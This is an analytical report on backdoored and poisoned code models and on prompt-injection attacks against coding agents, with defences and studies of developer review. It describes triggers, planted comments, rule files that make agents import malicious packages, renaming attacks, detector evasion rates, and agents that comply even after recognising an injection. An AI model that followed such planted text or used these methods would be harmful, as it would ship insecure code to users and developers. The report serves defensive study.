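The origin of a model is the easiest thing to check. A team should download it from the developer's own account and compare the file's hash with the published one. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature ties the file to a key that the developer holds. These checks can detect whether someone swapped or altered the file after publication, but not earlier poisoning, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model. They also miss a backdoor in the instructions of a customized model, the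 kind that *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* studies, because those instructions may not be part of the file.

The team should then pin the version, which means requesting one exact release instead of whichever one the model's name currently refers to. Schuster and colleagues observe that projects often don't track changes to parameter files as they do changes to code, so it helps to record the files' hash alongside the code. Pinning ensures that earlier test results still apply to the model in use. It doesn't show that the pinned version is clean, and a poisoned version stays in use until the team changes the pin. With a hosted model, the team also has to trust that the provider is running the version it names.

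Teams that fine-tune a model themselves can control the training data. The safest source is usually the company's own reviewed code. For each outside file, the team should record the repository, exact commit and contributor, so that it can remove everything from a source that later turns out to be bad. Reading a random sample by hand can miss poisoning, because the sample may contain no poisoned files or the reader may not recognize them. If 0.2% of the files are poisoned, as in the CodeGen experiments, a sample of 500 has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned file. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 1,500.

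Scanning the training set takes little effort and can work. For one of the four weaknesses, an existing scanner rule found every file from the simplest attack that Aghakhani and colleagues tested. But researchers have made poisoned examples that pass scanners. Schuster and colleagues tried two other detection methods, which look for files that cause unusual activity inside the model, and both did poorly. Depending on the attack, the methods would have discarded between 18% and 90% of the clean files, and in the worst case they caught only 39% of the poisoned ones. This was even with some of the attacker's files provided as examples, which a real defender would not have.

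A team with access to the parameters can also try to repair a suspect model by fine-pruning, which means removing parts that are mostly inactive on clean data and then training the rest on more clean data. In the poisoned GPT-2 models, this eliminated ECB as a first suggestion but lowered general accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points. It was much less effective on CodeGen. For path traversal, in which a user can reach files outside the intended folder, the simplest attack still succeeded on 55% of prompts after ten rounds of training, down from 80%. When Aghakhani and colleagues slipped ten poisoned files into the 10,000 supposedly clean ones used for fine-pruning, the attack succeeded on 65%. Fine-pruning is therefore more of a last resort than a reason to accept a suspect model, and replacing the model is usually simpler.

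The team can get some evidence of poisoning by giving the same prompts to models from different developers and investigating the tasks where only one model writes insecure code. Such a difference is weak evidence on its own, because clean models also make different mistakes. Models that agree may still be poisoned, since their developers may have collected the same poisoned pages or the prompts may lack the trigger.

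A sharper comparison uses one model and changes a single irrelevant detail, as CrowdStrike did. The team might run its tasks with and without the company's name, or with this year's date and next year's. Small effects take many answers to detect, and a team would need roughly 410 independent answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also advises companies to test a coding agent in the environment where they will use it. Such a test would include any trigger in the company's own files.

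### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose that a team sends a model 3,000 different prompts, checks every answer for one specific fault, such as the faulty account comparison, and finds none. If the model produces that fault with probability p on prompts of this kind, the chance of 3,000 clean answers in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 0.001, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate on such prompts is at most about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer.

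This bound is weaker if the team's check misses faults or the trials repeat prompts. If the check finds only half of the faulty answers, the bound doubles to about 0.2%. If the 3,000 trials were 60 prompts sent 50 times each, and the model reliably failed on certain prompts, the bound on the share of such prompts would be about 5%.

None of this applies to a trigger that was missing from the prompts. If a backdoor fires only on files with a certain copyright line, and none of the 3,000 prompts contains that line, a poisoned model can pass as easily as a clean one. Another 30,000 prompts without the line would not help. If the trigger is present, very few trials may be enough. In the CodeBreaker experiment with the text phrase, 185 of 400 suggestions were insecure when the trigger was present. At that rate, testing ten triggered prompts, with one suggestion each, would expose the backdoor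 more than 99% of the time. A team should therefore build its prompts from real files, with their original headers, project names, imported libraries and dates.

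## Controlling what the model reads

A clean model can still write altered logic if an attacker controls some of its context. Suppose an attacker adds a comment to one of the web shop's shared files, saying that invoice pages take the account number from the request. An agent that reads this file before writing `get_invoice` may follow the comment and produce the faulty comparison.

### Why a model may follow a comment

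The model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens. Markers may show where the user's message ends and a tool's output begins, but the model processes the markers and the text between them in the same way, as tokens that affect the probabilities of the next ones. In training data, code usually does what the comment above it describes, so a comment makes matching code more probable. Programmers rely on this when they write a comment and let the assistant fill in the code below it.

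Unfortunately, the tokens of a comment do not show who wrote it. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, divide the context into a part D that the developer wrote and an untrusted part U, such as imported files, pasted snippets and the output of other tools. The model draws its answer from

π( · | D ∪ U )

where π stands for the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. Only the union of the two parts appears in the formula, so an instruction has the same standing in either part unless something else enforces a difference. This is a simplification for models whose developers have trained them to give some sources priority. Such training only shifts the probabilities, however, and guarantees nothing.

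A vague request makes a planted instruction more effective. "Finish this file" doesn't specify what the finished code should do, so the model has to take the details from the file. Munir and colleagues compare the result to a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The developer may not know what the model has read. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven major coding assistants. All seven gathered context automatically, and none let users view, limit or log it.

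### Where outside text gets in

Outside text can reach a coding agent through at least six kinds of source:

| Entry point | How the text reaches the context | Who could plant something there |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | The agent opens a library's code or README to learn how to use it | Maintainers, contributors, or a thief who takes over a maintainer's account |
| Pasted snippets | The developer copies code from a forum, a blog or another model's answer | Anyone who can post |
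| Rule files | The agent program loads them at the start of a session | The publisher of a shared file, or anyone who can change the project's copy |
| Issue text | The developer asks the agent to fix a reported bug | On a public project, practically anyone |
| Retrieved pages | The agent searches for documentation | The owner of a page, and often its commenters |
| Tool output | Error messages, database records or chat messages come back from a tool | Whoever controls the data or the tool |

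The agent is supposed to follow rule files, while the other sources are mostly material for the task. Developers share rule files on public sites, along with skill files, which describe procedures that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from public registries. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, and nobody reviewed it for security.

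Some entry points are easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor. It added filenames to the prompt, so a filename could carry an instruction. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the descriptions of connected tools as an entry point. The agent reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so a malicious one can influence the agent before it calls the tool.

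### Ten models and a planted comment

*Hidden in the Comments* (October 2026) measures how often a model writes vulnerable code when a comment calls for it. Munir and colleagues wrote 700 unfinished programs in Flask, a Python framework for web applications. Each program takes user input and contains a comment, marked as a to-do item or an instruction, that describes an insecure way to handle that input. The tasks cover ten types of weakness, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal. For comparison, the researchers used 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments and the same prompt.

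The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5, CodeLlama and IBM's Granite. Each model completed each task once, always picking the most probable token. Five detectors then examined the code, and the researchers counted an answer as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of at least medium severity. They also checked that the answers carried out the task.

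Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of answers were vulnerable with the insecure comments, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. Of the vulnerable answers to the attack tasks, 86% to 91% contained a high- or critical-severity weakness, and common scanners missed most of the vulnerable code. One of the five detectors looks for fixed patterns that might resemble the requested weaknesses too closely. Without it, the vulnerability rates on the attack tasks fell to between 62% and 79% for eight models and to roughly half for the other two, still far above the ordinary rate.

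No type of model in the test was clearly safer. The four models that had only gone through pretraining averaged 86.5%, and the six further trained to follow instructions averaged 84.5%. In three pairs that shared the same pretraining, the further training lowered the rate by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points. The tendency to follow such comments must therefore already exist after pretraining. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In a side test with two models and 30 tasks, placing the comment at the top, middle or bottom of the file made no significant difference.

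These numbers are weaker evidence about hidden attacks than they seem. The prompt told the model to complete every part marked with a to-do comment, so a model that followed the insecure comment was doing what the user had asked. The experiment did not include an innocent request with the malicious comment hidden in a separate file. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a measure of compliance, not of successful attacks.

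The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the comment because the two sets of tasks differ. Every Flask program passes a user's input to a risky operation, while most of the ordinary tasks leave little room for a vulnerability. The rates would therefore differ widely even if the comments had no effect. In the early test of GitHub Copilot, about 40% of programs for risky tasks were vulnerable without any attacker. If these ten models did about as badly on the Flask programs with neutral comments, the planted comments would roughly double the rate. The paper's ratios, from 17 to 49, combine the effect of the comment with that of the task. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to test the same 700 programs with neutral comments, which they did not do.

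The study has several other limits. The planted comments stated their insecure aim bluntly, and a real attacker might be subtler. None of the ten weakness types concerns authorization, so the results don't apply directly to the invoice fault. The researchers tested no frontier model or finished product, apart from one illustrative example in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for insecure code but wrote the code when the request appeared as a to-do comment. They also did not examine whether a developer would have accepted or deployed the code. The study is good evidence that small open models raise few objections to an insecure instruction in a comment, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could get such a comment in front of a model and have the resulting code shipped.

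### Rule files that swap a package

Another study, *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), did test agents that many developers use. The researchers inserted text into ordinary rule files to make the agents import a malicious package instead of a well-known one such as NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work. The malicious package offers the same functions, so the generated program still works but also runs the attacker's code. For safety, the researchers kept their packages on a private server, and the attack code only printed a message.

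The researchers used a language model to help improve the inserted text, repeatedly rewriting it and keeping the versions that worked best on a test agent. The attacker did not need access to the victim's agent. The researchers tuned one text on OpenHands, an open-source agent, running the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, then tried it on other agents and models, changing the package names as needed. They counted only tasks for which the agent had imported the genuine package without the attack.

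| Agent and model | Malicious import, NumPy tasks | Malicious import, pandas tasks | Average over five packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5.5 | 39% | 98% | 76% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 91% | 73% |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 85% | 96% | 88% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 59% | 44% |

These models are from 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. In this experiment, models that solved more tasks were also easier to attack when the agent program was held fixed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to those models following rule files more faithfully. Popular packages were harder to replace, perhaps because the models were trained on many examples of their correct use.

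Claude Code followed the planted text at some point in 60 of the 87 NumPy tasks, although only 27 (31%) ended with the malicious package in the code. In the other 33, the agent imported the malicious package first, then went back to NumPy when the import failed because the package was not installed. It recognized the attack and refused in 16 tasks, and silently used NumPy in the remaining 11. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent identified the text as a prompt injection but complied anyway because the text was in the project's rule file.

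The attack was much weaker in large projects, with a success rate of 18.6% on 43 tasks that required changes across several files of an existing codebase. Wang and colleagues think the planted text had less influence because it made up a smaller part of the context. Most of the other tasks asked for a single new file, so the higher success rates may not apply to everyday work on a mature product. All the agents ran without asking for confirmation, and a developer who had to approve each new package might have stopped some of the attacks.

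A standard combination of handwritten injection tricks produced the malicious import in about 15% of tasks on average across five open models, compared with 79% for text tuned against the same agent and model. The blunt comments in *Hidden in the Comments* worked far more than 15% of the time. That study used different models and goals, but a likely reason for the higher rate is that Munir and colleagues told the models in their prompt to carry out the comments.

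A malicious package is easier to catch than the invoice fault because its name appears in the code. A team that allows only approved packages could block it automatically. An instruction in a rule file to compare account numbers from the request would add no unfamiliar name to the code. Wang and colleagues did not test instructions of that kind, but an agent that follows a rule about packages could plausibly follow one about account numbers.

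### Misleading code without any instruction

In *XOXO*, an attacker with permission to change a shared project renames variables or functions in code that the victim's assistant is likely to read. The attacker plants no instructions, the project behaves exactly as before, and the change looks like a harmless cleanup to a reviewer. But the new names change the probabilities of the tokens that the model writes next.

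Štorek and colleagues demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot in a web project. After they renamed one variable, Copilot wrote a search function vulnerable to SQL injection instead of the safe one it had written before. The attack still worked when they moved the variable to another file and imported it. They reported the problem to GitHub, and this particular attack no longer worked by the time they published.

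To find harmful names automatically, they wrote a program that tries many renamings and keeps those that make the model less confident. Confidence here is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer:

α(c) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where c is the context, y is the answer and |y| is its length in tokens. Two renamings that each lower α tend to lower it further together, so the program can combine them step by step until the answer goes wrong.

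The researchers tested eight models on short Python tasks, with three unrelated solved tasks as context. Among tasks that a model had solved correctly before the attack, renaming led to a bug in 84% of cases on average. On a separate set of security tasks, it led to working but vulnerable code in 52% of cases. The figures for the two commercial models were 50% for GPT-4.1 and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old, so current ones may do better or worse.

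The success rates measure how often some harmful renaming exists, not the chance that any particular renaming does harm. For the two commercial models, the search took more than 4,000 queries per security task on average. The attacker would also have to reproduce the victim's context closely enough for the renaming to work there. But if renaming a variable can remove a security check from the model's answer, a developer tidying up names could occasionally cause the same problem by accident.

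The resulting faults were often logic faults as this report defines them. The vulnerable answers usually left out a check that the safe ones contained, so nothing in them looked suspicious. For almost half of the tasks in one set, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. For example, one function by Claude 3.5 Sonnet went wrong only when its input was a single-element list.

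### Attacks that run commands at once

Poisoned context can also make an agent run an attacker's commands before anyone merges or deploys altered code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security program in which Claude Code only had to get a new project running. The project's setup step fetched a command from a server record that the attacker controlled and ran it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's account on that machine. No file in the project contained the malicious command, so reading the files would not have revealed it. Liu and colleagues found that poisoned rule files caused 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot to run unauthorized commands in 41% to 84% of tests, depending on the attacker's goal. A team can limit the damage by running agents in an isolated environment without passwords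 or keys, but this does not protect the code that the agent writes. Liu and colleagues also found that attackers could get around a ban on terminal access by having the agent put the malicious commands into source files, which the developer would run later.

### Using fewer sources

The simplest defence is to keep untrusted text out of the context. For the invoice function, an agent needs the database definitions, a trusted example page and the shop's rule about ownership. It probably doesn't need web search, the public issue tracker or a chat connection. The team can switch these off for the task and start a new session to clear out text from earlier work. If a stranger submits a bug report, a developer can write a short summary and give the agent only that. Unfamiliar projects belong in a separate workspace.

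Keeping text out of the context works against both instructions and misleading code, because the model cannot be influenced by text it never reads. The effect on altered code is hard to measure. The closest evidence is about commands, and it shows that the same poisoned project can be much more dangerous in one task than in another. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious scripts in 20 real projects and gave Codex with GPT-5.4 four kinds of task. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent fixing a bug reads and edits more selectively, so it is less likely to run the poisoned files directly.

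The defence fails when the malicious text is in a source that the task requires. An agent cannot update a library call without reading about the library, and the attacker in *XOXO* is a contributor whose code the team already trusts. If Wang and colleagues are right about why their attack was weaker in large projects, a smaller context might also give the remaining text more influence. A team that removes other sources should therefore be especially careful about its rule files.

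### Reviewing rule files as code

A rule file can affect every piece of code an agent writes, so a change to it deserves at least as much scrutiny as a change to the login code. A team could handle rule files and skill files as follows:

1. Keep them in the repository, and require a named owner to approve every change.
2. Write them in-house where possible. If the team uses a shared file, copy over only the parts it needs and pin that version.
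3. Check every package, web address and command that the file mentions. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the planted text had to name the malicious package.
4. Ask of each rule whether it could weaken a security decision. A line about where account numbers come from should prompt a question even though it names nothing suspicious.
5. Display invisible characters, which can hide instructions from a human reader.
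6. Finish the review before opening the project in an agent. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned configuration file run code before the user saw the warning about untrusted projects.

None of these studies measured how many malicious rules a human reviewer would catch. Wang and colleagues did test automatic detectors, on 100 harmless rule files and 100 copies with planted text:

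| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

Rule files are difficult for detectors because even a harmless one consists of instructions to a model. If one shared rule file in 100 were malicious, PIShield would flag on average about 0.8 malicious files and 10.9 harmless ones in every 100, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. A team that adopts only a few rule files a year could read every flagged file by hand. Files that weren't flagged would still need review, because even the best detector missed one malicious file in five.

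Careful review of rule files does not catch a comment planted in a dependency. Careful review would probably also miss the renamings in *XOXO*, because reviewers check whether a change affects the program's behavior, and these renamings do not.

### Marking untrusted text

Software can also label untrusted outside text before the model reads it. One such method, spotlighting, puts delimiters around the text, inserts a marker throughout it, or encodes it. The developer then adds a standing instruction for the model to treat the marked text as data and ignore any instructions in it.

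Munir and colleagues discuss spotlighting but did not test it, and they consider it less likely than training to restore the missing boundary. In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues added security rules to the agent's instructions, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent warned the user more often, but the number of successful attacks did not fall significantly, often because the warning came after the malicious script had run. A late warning would still be useful for altered code, since the developer could discard the code before merging it, but the experiment did not cover that case.

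Marking text by its source has two weaknesses that better labels would not fix. First, the software must know where each piece of text came from, and that information is easily lost. Once a developer pastes a forum answer into a project file and saves it, the answer looks like the team's own code. Second, marking guards only against instructions in the text. A model that treats a sample function purely as data may still copy its faulty comparison, since samples are meant to be imitated.

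Some designs enforce the boundary outside the model. One of them, CaMeL, isolates untrusted data and restricts what the agent may do with it. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with provable security. This approach is promising against attacks that run commands or steal files. It would probably do less against the invoice fault, because the agent has permission to write the invoice function.

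### Training models to rank instructions by source

Model developers can train a model to give some sources priority over others. The instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's standing instructions first, the user's request second, and tool output and other outside content last. The model trains on examples in which these levels conflict and learns to follow the higher one. Two related methods are StruQ, which trains the model to treat the prompt and the data as separate channels, and SecAlign, which trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions.

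In their survey, Maloyan and Namiot report that attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time with StruQ, and that SecAlign reduced their success rate from 96% to 2%. These figures are second-hand and cover prompt injection in general, not altered code. Maloyan and Namiot also cite Anthropic's own claim that Claude 3.7 blocked 88% of injections, and warn that attackers who adapt to a defence would probably do better.

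Recent tests suggest that models have become harder to hijack but still fail some of the time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants in a public competition made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including during coding tasks. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which made their work easier, but they had to conceal the attack from the user. The results depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, which supports the idea that training helps.

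*AutoRedClaw* (2026) found higher rates in a much smaller test. Of 30 planted instructions, seven worked on Codex and five on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both tests counted harmful actions by the agent, so neither measures how often the models would quietly write a logic fault. Even a low success rate per attempt can leave a substantial risk, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63%.

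Ranking sources by trust does not help if the attacker can write to a trusted one. Agents are designed to treat rule files as authoritative, and this authority can override a correct suspicion, as it did in the three cases where Claude Code suspected a problem but failed anyway. A model that obeys trusted sources more reliably might even be more vulnerable to a poisoned rule file, which would fit the finding that more capable models were easier to attack this way.

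Training has so far failed against misleading code. Štorek and colleagues trained models on examples of their attack, and it still succeeded more than 87% of the time on every model they tested. They conclude that the attack exploits a general inconsistency in how models handle code with the same meaning but different names. Ranking instructions would not address this inconsistency.

### Filtering the context

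A filter removes suspicious parts of the context before the model reads it. A crude filter would delete all comments from outside code. This would stop instructions hidden in them, but it would also remove useful explanations and leave misleading names in the code.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, built a more selective filter. It parses the outside code and picks out the parts that can influence a model without necessarily changing what the program does, such as comments, text strings and names. It also picks out blocks that seem unconnected to the rest of the program. Each part then goes through up to three checks:

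1. Fixed rules look for typical injection phrases, invisible characters and other structural oddities.
2. A small language model on the team's own computer measures how improbable the tokens in each part are. Text that an attacker has optimized by machine often contains very unlikely sequences.
3. For the remaining suspicious parts, the filter replaces the part with something neutral and measures how much the small model's prediction changes. A large change suggests that the part is steering the output.

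The filter removes or neutralizes whatever fails a check, but only in the copy sent to the coding model, so the team's source files don't change. Because the small model does the scoring, the method also works with a hosted coding model whose parameters are secret.

On six types of attack, including *XOXO*, CodeSentinel achieved an average F1 score of 0.80. The F1 score combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged parts that are really malicious:

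F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.80 would mean that the filter missed one malicious part in five and that one alarm in five was false. The best of three earlier tools scored 0.70. CodeSentinel also reduced the success of the attacks on three commercial models:

| Model | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 7.7% |
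| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.3% | 5.8% |

The filter thus stopped at least about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. These figures are only a rough guide for a coding agent, because the models are among their makers' smaller ones and two of the six attack types try to fool models that review code rather than write it. The filter also reduced performance on harmless code. On one set of programming problems, the share that the model solved fell by 6.2 percentage points. On a test of completing code in larger projects, exact matches fell by 32.7 points, although the completions remained similar. Cheng and colleagues attribute this drop to changes in surface wording.

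When the attacker knew how the filter worked, CodeSentinel's overall score fell from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74. The paper calls this score F1 in one place and AUROC in another, but it is probably AUROC, since 0.82 matches the AUROC reported elsewhere in the paper. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks malicious parts above harmless ones. If so, 0.62 is only modestly better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

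Other filters have also done badly against determined attackers. Maloyan and Namiot cite tests of six prompt-injection detectors whose makers had reported that at most 12% of attacks got through. When the testers adapted their attacks to each detector, between 78% and 93% got through. Filters are therefore more useful against widely copied attack text than against an attacker who has studied the team's tools. CodeSentinel also examines one context at a time, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully handle an attack spread across many files or a long agent session.

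## Deciding whether to accept the output

If choosing the model and controlling its context don't prevent the faulty comparison, it reaches a developer, who decides whether to keep it and, with a coding agent, which of the agent's actions to allow. Developers may accept faulty code because it seems to work, because code that someone else wrote is hard to read, because approving prompts has become routine, or because time is short. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and the best experiment is now old.

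### Thirty professionals and a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 30 professional developers from three companies, split into three groups of ten. One group had a code-generation tool, which writes a whole snippet from a plain-language request. Another had a code-completion tool, which suggests how to continue a line the developer has begun. The third had no AI tool. The researchers had secretly poisoned the CodeGen model behind both tools so that ordinary words such as "sql query" triggered insecure suggestions.

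Each developer had three tasks:

1. Encrypt social security numbers for storage. The tools suggested the weak ECB mode and a constant key, which anyone who can read the code can also read.
2. Fetch student records from a database. The suggested query allowed SQL injection.
3. Look up the network address of a website by running a system command. The suggested code allowed command injection, in which a user's input makes the server run a command of the user's choice.

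The researchers then checked the finished code by hand. This is the share of developers in each group whose code had each weakness:

| Weakness | Code generation | Code completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant key | 100% | 80% | 44.4% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11.1% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

One developer without a tool did not finish the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine. In the code-generation group, 33 of the 34 vulnerable results contained the tool's insecure suggestion.

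In the SQL task, the code-generation tool changed the source of injectable queries but not how often they occurred. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote an injectable query themselves, and the researchers quote one of the ten as saying he had made his query safe by accident while removing errors.

The groups are small, and the evidence for the other differences varies in strength. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p-values for the difference between the code-generation and no-tool groups of about 0.005 for the weak mode, 0.01 for the constant key and 0.07 for command injection. The last result could fairly easily be chance. The study also had no group with a clean assistant, so it cannot separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of having an assistant. It is better evidence of what developers do when a tool offers them insecure code.

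Most members of the completion group began by searching the web, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in a complete example. Members of the code-generation group mostly started from the tool's answer. The completion group therefore did better for reasons that had little to do with vigilance.

Twelve of the 30 developers worked mainly in cybersecurity, four in each group. The eight specialists who had a tool did no better than the other developers who had one. All eight used a constant key, and across the four weaknesses 25 of their 32 results were vulnerable (78%), compared with 33 of 48 (69%) for the others. That gap is too small to show that specialists do worse. Interviews afterwards showed that most of the specialists already knew about these dangers but had concentrated on making the program work. Some were unfamiliar with safe encryption practice, so the specialists' knowledge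 varied widely.

The tasks were not part of anyone's real job, and CodeGen is far weaker than current models. A modern assistant may suggest ECB much less often, but the way people respond to insecure suggestions has probably changed less than the tools have. None of the tasks involved authorization, so the study gives no direct estimate of how many developers would accept the faulty invoice function.

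### Trust earned by code that works

Developers in the code-generation group typically skimmed the suggestion, ran it, and submitted it if the output looked right. Four were not confident that they understood their own code. All ten rated the command task "very easy".

Running code is a sensible check for many errors. How much it reveals about a particular fault depends on how often code with that fault would pass the same check:

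odds of a fault after the check = odds before × P(pass | faulty) / P(pass | sound)

If a fault makes a function crash, P(pass | faulty) is close to zero, so a successful run almost rules the fault out. The faulty invoice function, however, shows customers their own invoices just as the correct version does. P(pass | faulty) and P(pass | correct) are then both close to 1, so the developer learns almost nothing about the fault from a successful run, though a hundred such runs would still make the assistant seem reliable.

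In the survey that Oh and colleagues ran before their experiment, the 238 participants, mostly students, usually explained their trust in assistants by whether suggestions were correct and did what they wanted. Only three mentioned security. Half said they often or always trusted completions, compared with 12% for generated snippets, yet in the experiment the snippet-generating tool led to more vulnerable code. The survey and the experiment had different participants, but stated distrust seems to be weak protection. That is a reason for caution about *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024), in which 27 software professionals generally said in interviews that they mistrusted AI suggestions and checked them much as they would check a person's code.

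In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related tasks. An assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, was available to 33 of them. The assistant group wrote secure code less often on four tasks. For example, 21% of them encrypted text securely, compared with 43% of the others. But on all five tasks, the assistant group rated its answers as more secure on average. People with insecure answers also tended to trust the assistant more. On a task about restricting access to files, people with insecure answers rated the assistant's ability to write secure code 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 among those with secure answers.

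The harm to security is less certain than the overconfidence. The assistant's effect across all five tasks was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and no single task showed a significant effect in the paper's regressions after correction for multiple tests. Another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues (2023), found less harm. Klemmer and colleagues report that developers in that experiment who wrote C with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs than those without. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one C task, so the language or type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Both experiments used models from several generations ago and are now mainly of historical interest.

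### The effort of reading code one did not write

Someone who writes the invoice function by hand has to decide where each account number comes from, while someone who accepts a finished version can miss that the code takes it from the wrong place. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observation of them coding with assistants, found that the engineers now tended to think about security when reviewing the result, whereas they used to do so while writing the code.

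Developers say that reviewing generated code is hard. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, 55% had difficulty with large or multi-file changes, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of generated code. Even so, 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

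Many people miss faults in code even when asked to look for them, so lack of effort is only part of the problem. In the survey by Oh and colleagues, participants had to mark the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. Although 68.5% had taken a university course in computer security, 41.2% found a flaw in how the code handled keys, 18.5% found a flaw in its encryption, and 8.4% found both.

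Access control, the category that includes the invoice fault, seems particularly difficult. ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed* reports on 805,663 attempts to repair flaws on SecureFlag's training platform. About a quarter of all attempts failed, compared with about three in ten for access control. Some developers disabled the control they were supposed to apply, and others rewrote the code without removing the fault. They were among the least likely to ask for a hint, which suggests that many thought they had succeeded. SecureFlag sells security training, so it benefits from such findings, and exercises may differ from real projects. But someone who can't repair an access check in an exercise will probably struggle to judge one written by a model.

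Surveys may overstate how carefully people read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 73.9% of 115 practitioners said they manually reviewed an agent's changes. The paper cites an eye-tracking study that found reviewers treated code labeled as AI-written differently from how they said they would. None of these newer studies planted a fault in an agent's work to see how many developers caught it, so the poisoned-assistant experiment is still more direct evidence.

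### Repeated approval prompts

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or use the internet. This gives the developer a chance to stop the agent, but the prompts can arrive so often that developers stop reading them. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

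Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone is poor evidence of carelessness, because if one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect supervisor would still approve 99%. The useful measure is how many harmful requests people approve. An experiment by Yan, described in the same paper, comes closer to measuring this. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's work, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped fewer of these actions than case-by-case approval did. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to decide at a prompt.

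Some approval prompts are hard to judge even when read carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how risky automatic approval is in general.

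Developers who review code carefully do not seem to apply the same care to these prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% for everyone else, and the difference was not significant. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. General warnings are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

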